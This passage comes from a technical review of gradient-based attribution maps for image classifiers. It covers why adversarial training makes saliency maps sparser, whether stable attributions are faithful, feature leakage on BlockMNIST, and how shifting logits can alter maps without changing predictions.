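If sparse weights were the whole explanation, an ordinary $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights should work as well as adversarial training. Chalasani and colleagues tried both and measured how much each raised the Gini index of the IG maps above that of ordinary training:

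| Dataset and model | Gini rise, adversarial | Accuracy lost | Gini rise, $\ell_1$ penalty | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
| Mushroom records, logistic regression | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spam records, logistic regression | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

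The penalty did about as well as adversarial training in logistic regression, as the theory predicts, but much worse in the convolutional networks. These results held at comparable accuracy when the strength of both methods varied. Sparse weights therefore don't explain the sparse maps of deep networks. The proof also doesn't suit photographs, because neighbouring pixels are far from independent even when the class is known.

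### The dual norm

A more general argument looks at the gradient itself. Let $g$ now stand for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. To first order, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the loss by $\delta\cdot g$. As with a linear classifier, the best attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$ shifts every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its derivative's sign, so

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\delta\cdot g=\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|=\epsilon\,\|g\|_1 .$$

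The dual norm of $g$ is the largest inner product between $g$ and a step of unit norm, and the dual of $\ell_\infty$ is $\ell_1$. In *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024) conclude that for small perturbation budgets, $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training is roughly ordinary training plus an $\ell_1$ penalty on the gradient map.

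The $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual, so an $\ell_2$ budget penalises $\|g\|_2$ instead. The gradients $(5,0)$ and $(3,4)$ both have an $\ell_2$ norm of 5, so $\ell_2$ training penalises them equally. Their $\ell_1$ norms are 5 and 7, so $\ell_\infty$ training favours $(5,0)$, which is nonzero at only one pixel.

The penalty applies to the gradient of the loss, which differs slightly from the attribution map that people look at. With two classes, the loss gradient is the gradient of the score difference multiplied by the probability of the wrong class. If the network correctly classifies an image with 99% confidence, the penalty on that image's map is therefore only a hundredth of its full strength.

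### The theorem of 2026

The first-order argument shows which gradients training discourages, but not what kind of network it finally produces. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a result about the outcome for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and labels of 0 or 1. Their objective adds three parts:

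- the average loss on the unaltered training inputs;
- the average distance by which an attacker within the budget can raise the output $f$ for inputs labelled 0, or lower it for inputs labelled 1;
- weight decay, a penalty with strength $\lambda$ on the squared weights.

For some losses, the first two parts add up to the adversarial training objective. Suppose outputs lie between 0 and 1 and the loss is $|f(x)-y|$. For an input labelled 0, the worst loss within the budget is $\max f$, which equals the ordinary loss $f(x)$ plus the increase an attacker can cause, $\max f-f(x)$. With cross-entropy, the usual loss, the two objectives differ.

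The theorem lets the number of training examples $n$ and the number of hidden units grow while $\epsilon$ and $\lambda$ shrink towards zero at the same rate. The budget must not shrink too fast. Using as many hidden units as examples and setting $\epsilon=\lambda=n^{-1/3}$ meets the conditions. Some subsequence of the best networks then converges to a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss, and among all classifiers with that loss, it minimises

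$$\int\|\nabla f(x)\|_1\,p(x)\,dx+\alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}.$$

Here $p$ is the density of the data, $\alpha$ is the limit of $\lambda/\epsilon$, and $[f]_{\mathcal B}$ is the smallest weight-decay penalty among all networks that compute $f$, including infinitely wide ones. In this limit, the attack term breaks ties between equally good classifiers by the size of their gradients.

For a linear classifier $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$, the gradient is $w$ everywhere and the expression becomes

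$$\|w\|_1+\alpha\|w\|_2 .$$

With $\alpha=1$, the penalty is 10 for the weights $(5,0)$ and 12 for $(3,4)$. The second term matters when two neighbouring pixels almost always have the same brightness. The weights $(1,0)$ and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ then give almost the same predictions and have the same $\ell_1$ norm, but the $\ell_2$ norm falls from 1 to 0.71 when the pixels share the weight. The theory therefore doesn't imply that the map will break up into isolated dots.

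Lunk and colleagues illustrate the tie-breaking with points in a plane. In a central square, the labels are random with equal odds, so every boundary through it is equally accurate on average. Ordinary training produced a jagged boundary there. Both their objective and standard adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ budget produced boundaries with long stretches parallel to the axes, where the gradient involves only one coordinate. With an $\ell_2$ budget, the boundaries were roughly diagonal.

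### Testing for sparsity

Lunk and colleagues then tested standard adversarial training on ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, with five random seeds, and on pretrained ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet. The gradients of adversarially trained networks had smaller $\ell_1$ norms and more entries below fixed thresholds, even with small perturbation budgets that reduced accuracy only slightly. But shrinking every entry by the same factor would improve both measures without making the gradient sparser.

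Hoyer sparsity avoids this problem because it ignores scale. For a gradient $g$ with $d$ entries it is

$$\frac{\sqrt d-\|g\|_1/\|g\|_2}{\sqrt d-1},$$

which is 0 when all entries have the same size and 1 when only one is nonzero. It rose with the training budget on both datasets. When Lunk and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 networks with an $\ell_2$ budget instead, robustness and the $\ell_1$ norm changed, but Hoyer sparsity didn't rise and even fell slightly at larger budgets. Stronger weight decay hardly affected it either. The $\ell_2$ result is the best evidence for the theory, because the dual norm predicts this difference between the two budgets and a general benefit of robustness would not.

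The maps may not be very sparse in absolute terms. Lunk and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer to tell frogs from ships in CIFAR-10, the setting closest to the theorem. Hoyer sparsity was 0.12 after ordinary training, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 with their own objective. A Gaussian noise map of the same size would score about 0.21. In the ImageNet networks, very few gradient entries were exactly zero, though most were close.

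The theorem's setting also differs from that of the networks people use. It covers one hidden layer, two classes and a variant of the usual objective, and it assumes training finds the best possible weights. It describes what happens as the budget approaches zero, whereas the measured sparsity was greatest at large budgets. Lunk and colleagues expect it to extend to several classes and to deep residual networks, but they haven't proved this.

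### Alignment without sparsity

Sparsity doesn't seem to be the reason that gradients look meaningful, because networks adversarially trained with an $\ell_2$ budget appear to have aligned gradients without becoming sparser. Srinivas and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks this way and found that their gradients resembled the diffusion score at moderate strengths. Lunk and colleagues found no rise in Hoyer sparsity with the same architecture, dataset and kind of budget. Networks trained with noise or gradient penalties also had aligned gradients, and neither method favours individual pixels. However, the two groups trained separate networks, so measuring both properties on one set of $\ell_2$-trained networks would strengthen the evidence.

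The dual norm therefore better explains sparsity, including the higher Gini indices that Bhusal and colleagues measured after $\ell_\infty$ training, while off-manifold robustness better explains alignment. The distance argument implies that a linear classifier's gradient would copy the whole image, including the carpet in a picture of a cat on a carpet. Following such a gradient could only brighten or darken the image, so the argument can't explain how following a gradient turns the cat into a dog. Steps along the surface of natural images could produce that change.

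The two better explanations make incompatible assumptions about the data. Lunk and colleagues assume that the data have a positive density everywhere in the input region, while the off-manifold robustness explanation assumes that they fill only a thin surface. The explanations can also favour different gradients. Suppose two-pixel images vary only along the direction $(0.6,\,0.8)$, and a linear classifier's score must rise by 5 per unit of distance in that direction. The gradient $(3,4)$ produces this rise and lies exactly along the data. The gradient $(0,\,6.25)$ produces the same rise, but 36% of its squared length is perpendicular to the data.

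An $\ell_2$ budget favours $(3,4)$, which has an $\ell_2$ norm of 5, over $(0,\,6.25)$, which has one of 6.25. An $\ell_\infty$ budget favours $(0,\,6.25)$ because its $\ell_1$ norm is 6.25, compared with 7 for $(3,4)$. If deep networks behave the same way, training with an $\ell_\infty$ budget should produce sparser gradients that follow natural images less closely than those from training with an $\ell_2$ budget. Srinivas and colleagues didn't test this prediction, since they measured sensitivity along and away from the surface only for $\ell_2$ adversarial training.

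## Whether a stable attribution is a faithful one

An attribution is faithful to the degree that it reports what the model in fact used. The usual case for treating stability as a sign of faithfulness has three steps:

- A model that gives similar inputs the same output decides them for the same reasons.
- A faithful attribution reports those reasons.
- Faithful attributions of similar inputs are therefore similar.

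One argument for linking stability to faithfulness is that an attribution that changes sharply between two near-identical images must be wrong about at least one of them. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola made a similar argument in 2018. They held that an explanation must stay roughly constant near a point to be valid around it, and that a stable explanation can stand in for the model there. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still argues that robust explanations should help researchers find faithful ones.

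Even a sound version of this argument would show only that unstable attributions are unfaithful, not that stable ones are faithful. The constant map that Yeh and colleagues call vacuous, for example, is perfectly stable.

### The same output for different reasons

The function $f(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2)$ is a counterexample to the first step of the argument. At $(0.51,\,0.50)$ the output is 0.51 and comes entirely from the first feature. At $(0.50,\,0.51)$, about 0.014 away, the output is still 0.51 but comes entirely from the second feature. The input gradient changes from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, and IG with a zero baseline changes from $(0.51,\,0)$ to $(0,\,0.51)$. Both methods correctly move all the credit to the second feature, even though the local Lipschitz ratio for the gradient is 100.

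Functions like this are common in neural networks. A few ReLU units can compute a maximum, and many convolutional networks have max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest of several neighbouring activations. A stricter definition of similar inputs, which requires close outputs as well as the same class, doesn't help either, because the outputs here are identical.

The function follows the same rule at both inputs, picking the larger feature, and one could argue that this rule is the reason for both outputs. But an attribution can't express the rule, because it only gives each feature a score. Shapley values, which KernelSHAP estimates, instead average what each feature adds over every order in which the features could replace their baseline values. With a baseline of zero, the first feature adds 0.51 if it comes first and 0.01 if it comes second, so it gets 0.26. The second feature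 gets 0.25. At the other input the two values swap, so each changes by only 0.01.

IG is unstable here and the Shapley values are stable for the same function and baseline, though both sets of scores add up to the output. Sarpong and Commey conclude more generally that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a heat map means little unless those assumptions are stated with it.

### Whether the map or the network is at fault

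The gradient maps before and after an attack can both be correct, so Ghorbani and colleagues blame the difference on the network's fragility rather than on the attribution method. They therefore suggest defences that change the network, such as encoding the input more coarsely or limiting its nonlinearity.

Their argument justifies the gradient as a measure of sensitivity to very small changes, but many readers take an attribution map to show what would happen if a feature were missing. Suppose we lower the first feature by 0.50 in the example of the maximum. At $(0.51,\,0.50)$ the output falls by 0.01, while the gradient predicts a fall of 0.50. At $(0.50,\,0.51)$ the output does not change, as the gradient predicts. The true effects at the two inputs differ by 0.01 and the predicted effects by 0.50, so the errors in the two predictions must add up to at least 0.49.

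The preprint of *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (Yeh et al., 2019) includes a theorem that if an explanation is much more sensitive than the model, the gap between the two sensitivities sets a lower bound on the explanation's worst infidelity near the input. Some instability therefore counts against an explanation, even if every gradient is correct.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also doubt that explanations should always be stable. They imagine a classifier that relies on the object in each picture and, in some pictures, on background noise as well. They say that whether the explanation should include the noisy pixels depends on its purpose. Someone debugging the model wants an exact trace from output to input, which should include the noise. Someone who wants to understand both the model and the subject matter needs the features that the model uses consistently across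 a neighbourhood of similar inputs. For that purpose, they say, the explanation may have to be more robust than the model.

An explanation that is more stable than the model it explains must leave out some of the model's behavior. If an engineer suspects that a skin-cancer classifier sometimes reacts to a ruler at the edge of the photograph, an attribution map that shows only the consistently used features could hide that fault.

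Tests of faithfulness require the same kind of choice. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the form of the explanation, the disclosure rules and the purpose of the disclosure can help justify a particular test. Its case study is a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo for selecting the reasons in adverse action notices, which tell people why a lender turned them down.

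### Whether large gradients mark useful pixels

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption that pixels with large input gradients matter more to the prediction than pixels with small ones. Their measure, DiffROAR, takes four steps:

1. Train a network and compute its input gradient for every image.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the $k$% of pixels with the largest gradients in each image, and another that keeps only the $k$% with the smallest. Set all other pixels to zero.
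3. Train a new network of the same architecture on each copy.
4. Subtract the test accuracy on the small-gradient copy from the test accuracy on the large-gradient copy.

A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means that the pixels with the smallest gradients are more informative about the class than those with the largest. The new networks are necessary because images with most of their pixels missing are unlike anything in the original network's training data. Without retraining, the results were inconsistent across architectures and datasets.

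Ordinary ResNets failed the test on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-10, a set of ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes, with negative scores whenever $k$ was below about 40%. Small fully connected networks did about as well as a random ranking on Fashion-MNIST and better than random on photographs of house numbers. Adversarially trained networks had positive scores on all four datasets, and training with larger perturbation budgets gave higher scores. With $k$ at 20%, the ordinary versions of three other architectures scored roughly −5, 2 and 1 percentage points, while adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 6/255 raised the score to roughly 15.

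DiffROAR measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may not be what the original network used. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they have to assume the two networks learn the same features. They also note that the test is useless if every pixel carries the same information, since any ranking then scores zero.

The shape of the mask may give adversarially trained networks a further advantage. Their gradients often outline the object, so the new network could identify a dog, for example, from the shape of the kept region alone. Shah and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with random noise in place of zeros and got the same results, but the outline could remain visible against the noise.

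### A digit and an uninformative block

Shah and colleagues built a dataset, BlockMNIST, so that they would know which part of an image a network had used. Each image consists of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other always contains the same square pattern of lines, which provides no information about the class. Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the uninformative block left almost every prediction unchanged.

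The ordinary networks' gradients highlighted both blocks anyway, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues suspected that the ordinary gradients were marking places where the digit appears in other images, an effect they call feature leakage. When they tested this by putting the digit in the top block of every image, the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

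A gradient in the uninformative block is correct, because the network has learned to look for digits in both places and a few digit-like strokes there could well change the class score. Shah and colleagues accept this reading, but warn that a user who asks which part of this image mattered will wrongly conclude that the square pattern did.

They also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified version of the data. In its simplest form, each input is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, is the label, $1$ or $-1$, and the other nine are zero. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, they showed that there is a classifier with the largest possible margin whose gradient has these absolute values at every input, up to a common factor:

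$$(1,1,1,1,1,0,0,0,0,0).$$

The normalised map is therefore the same for every input, which makes it as stable as a map can be. It correctly leaves out the five numbers that never matter, but it can't show which of the other five determined a given prediction. A network adversarially trained with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.35 highlighted only the number that held the label, so its map correctly changes from one input to another. The proof of this behaviour assumes a conjecture about what adversarial training converges to.

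Multiplying the gradient by the input, as IG does with a baseline of zero, would solve the problem in the ten-number example, because the other numbers are all zero. That doesn't solve the problem for BlockMNIST, where the uninformative block contains visible lines. IG, SmoothGrad and three other attribution methods highlighted that block in ordinary networks. The leakage disappeared in adversarially trained networks, except with one method on the ResNet.

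These results show that adversarial training can make gradients more faithful as well as more stable, but not that the stability causes the faithfulness, since Shah and colleagues changed the whole network and didn't vary attribution stability separately.

### Changing the map without changing the predictions

Most gradient maps explain a class's logit, not its probability. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out that anyone can change these maps at will without affecting the predictions. If we add the same function $g(x)$ to every logit $f_i(x)$, the probabilities stay the same because the extra factor cancels:

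$$\frac{e^{f_i(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)+g(x)}}=\frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}} .$$

Adding the same function $g$ to every logit $f_i$ leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but it changes the gradient of each logit from $\nabla f_i$ to $\nabla f_i+\nabla g$. Suppose the logits of two classes are $x_1$ and $-x_1$, so that only the first feature matters. Adding $10x_2$ to both changes the gradient for the first class from $(1,0)$ to $(1,10)$. The second feature now dominates the gradient map, although it has no effect on the probabilities.

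An extreme choice of $g$ makes any classifier's map perfectly stable. Pick any picture $w$ and let

$$g(x)=w\cdot x-\max_j f_j(x).$$

The highest logit then equals $w\cdot x$ at every input, so the gradient map for the predicted class is always the picture $w$. The network makes the same predictions with the same confidence as before, and its gradient map gets a perfect score on every measure of attribution stability.

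*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrated a similar manipulation on VGG19, a standard image classifier. Grad-CAM maps computed from the altered network's logits highlighted the upper left corner of the image regardless of where the object was, but maps computed from its probabilities were unchanged.

Some regularisers penalise changes in the gradient of the correct class's logit. A network could also satisfy these by learning a suitable $g$ during training, without changing its probabilities. Joo and colleagues' networks probably didn't rely on this much, because their maps also became better at finding pixels that raise the probability of the correct class. IG-NORM avoids the problem because it computes attributions for the loss, which $g$ doesn't affect.

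Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a small, rapid ripple to the loss can greatly change its gradient. For example, adding $0.001\sin(10{,}000\,x_1)$ changes the loss by at most 0.001 but its derivative with respect to $x_1$ by up to 10. A stability test would detect this manipulation because the ripple makes the gradient swing back and forth over tiny distances, but it wouldn't detect the constant picture $w$, which is the same for every input.

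Srinivas and Fleuret recommend avoiding attributions based on logit gradients. They suggest that these gradients may look meaningful because they describe which images the network treats as typical of a class, rather than how it tells the classes apart.

### Smoothing the map or retraining the network

Tests of the link between stability and faithfulness need to separate smoothing from retraining, since both can make an attribution map steadier. Smoothing changes only the explanation of an existing model, and the smoothed map may describe that model inaccurately. A steadier map produced by retraining may be entirely accurate, but it describes the retrained model rather than the original.

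Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, proved that a model's robustness determines the robustness of its explanations, so a robust model has robust explanations "for free". For other models, smoothing the function with a kernel makes explanations strictly more robust but may make them less faithful. Tan and Tian proved this trade-off for SmoothGrad and supported their theory with experiments on six explanation methods and four network architectures.

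The maximum function shows how the trade-off works. The table gives the exact SmoothGrad average at the two inputs for different amounts of Gaussian noise added to each feature.

| Standard deviation of noise | Map at (0.51, 0.50) | Map at (0.50, 0.51) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.00, 1.00) |
| 0.01 | (0.76, 0.24) | (0.24, 0.76) |
| 0.1 | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.47, 0.53) |
| 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) |

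More noise makes the maps steadier but removes the information about which feature set the output. Whether this makes them less faithful depends on how much the test changes the input. Raising the first feature of $(0.51,\,0.50)$ by 0.005 raises the output by 0.005, which the unsmoothed gradient predicts exactly. With noise of 0.1, the smoothed gradient predicts only about half of that. But lowering the first feature by 0.50 lowers the output by only 0.01, and the smoothed gradient's prediction of 0.26 is closer than the unsmoothed gradient's 0.50.

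*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) reports a similarly mixed result for MeTFA, a procedure that stabilises the explanations of a fixed model. MeTFA slightly lowered the faithfulness of some attribution methods on standard measures, but significantly raised it on versions of those measures designed to be robust. The paper suggests that the original explanations scored well on the standard measures partly by fitting artefacts. That may be right, but a measure that rewards robustness will tend to favour a procedure that adds it, so the improvement is weak evidence of faithfulness to the prediction for the original image.

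The conflict disappears if the smoothed function also makes the predictions, as in randomised smoothing. With enough samples, SmoothGrad then gives the gradient of the function the user relies on. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* describes the more common case, in which SmoothGrad explains a smoothed surrogate while the original network makes the predictions.

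Retraining avoids the surrogate, but explanations of the retrained network don't apply to the old network's decisions. If a hospital wants to know why its old classifier flagged a scan last year, even a stable map from the retrained network can't explain it, because the new network may no longer use the feature that led the old one to flag the scan.

A common type of faithfulness test might not reveal that an attribution map came from the wrong network. Srinivas and Fleuret trained several ResNet-18 networks, including an ordinary one and one with a gradient penalty, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They used each network's gradients to choose the least important pixels, replaced these with the image's average colour, and measured how well the ordinary network classified the result. It kept more of its accuracy when the gradients came from the network trained with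 the penalty than when they were its own. The other network's gradients may have better described how the ordinary network responds to large changes, or they may just have been better for locating the background.

Newer experiments also measure faithfulness separately. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) trained networks on data with a deliberate shortcut and gave them guidance about which parts of an image should matter. One training term made networks more resistant to the shortcut but lowered the fidelity of their explanations. Other terms made gradient explanations more plausible but improved fidelity less consistently. The paper didn't test attribution stability, and it uses "robustness" to mean resistance to shortcuts. It also notes that high fidelity doesn't mean the model relies on the right evidence, because a faithful map of a network that uses a shortcut will highlight the shortcut.
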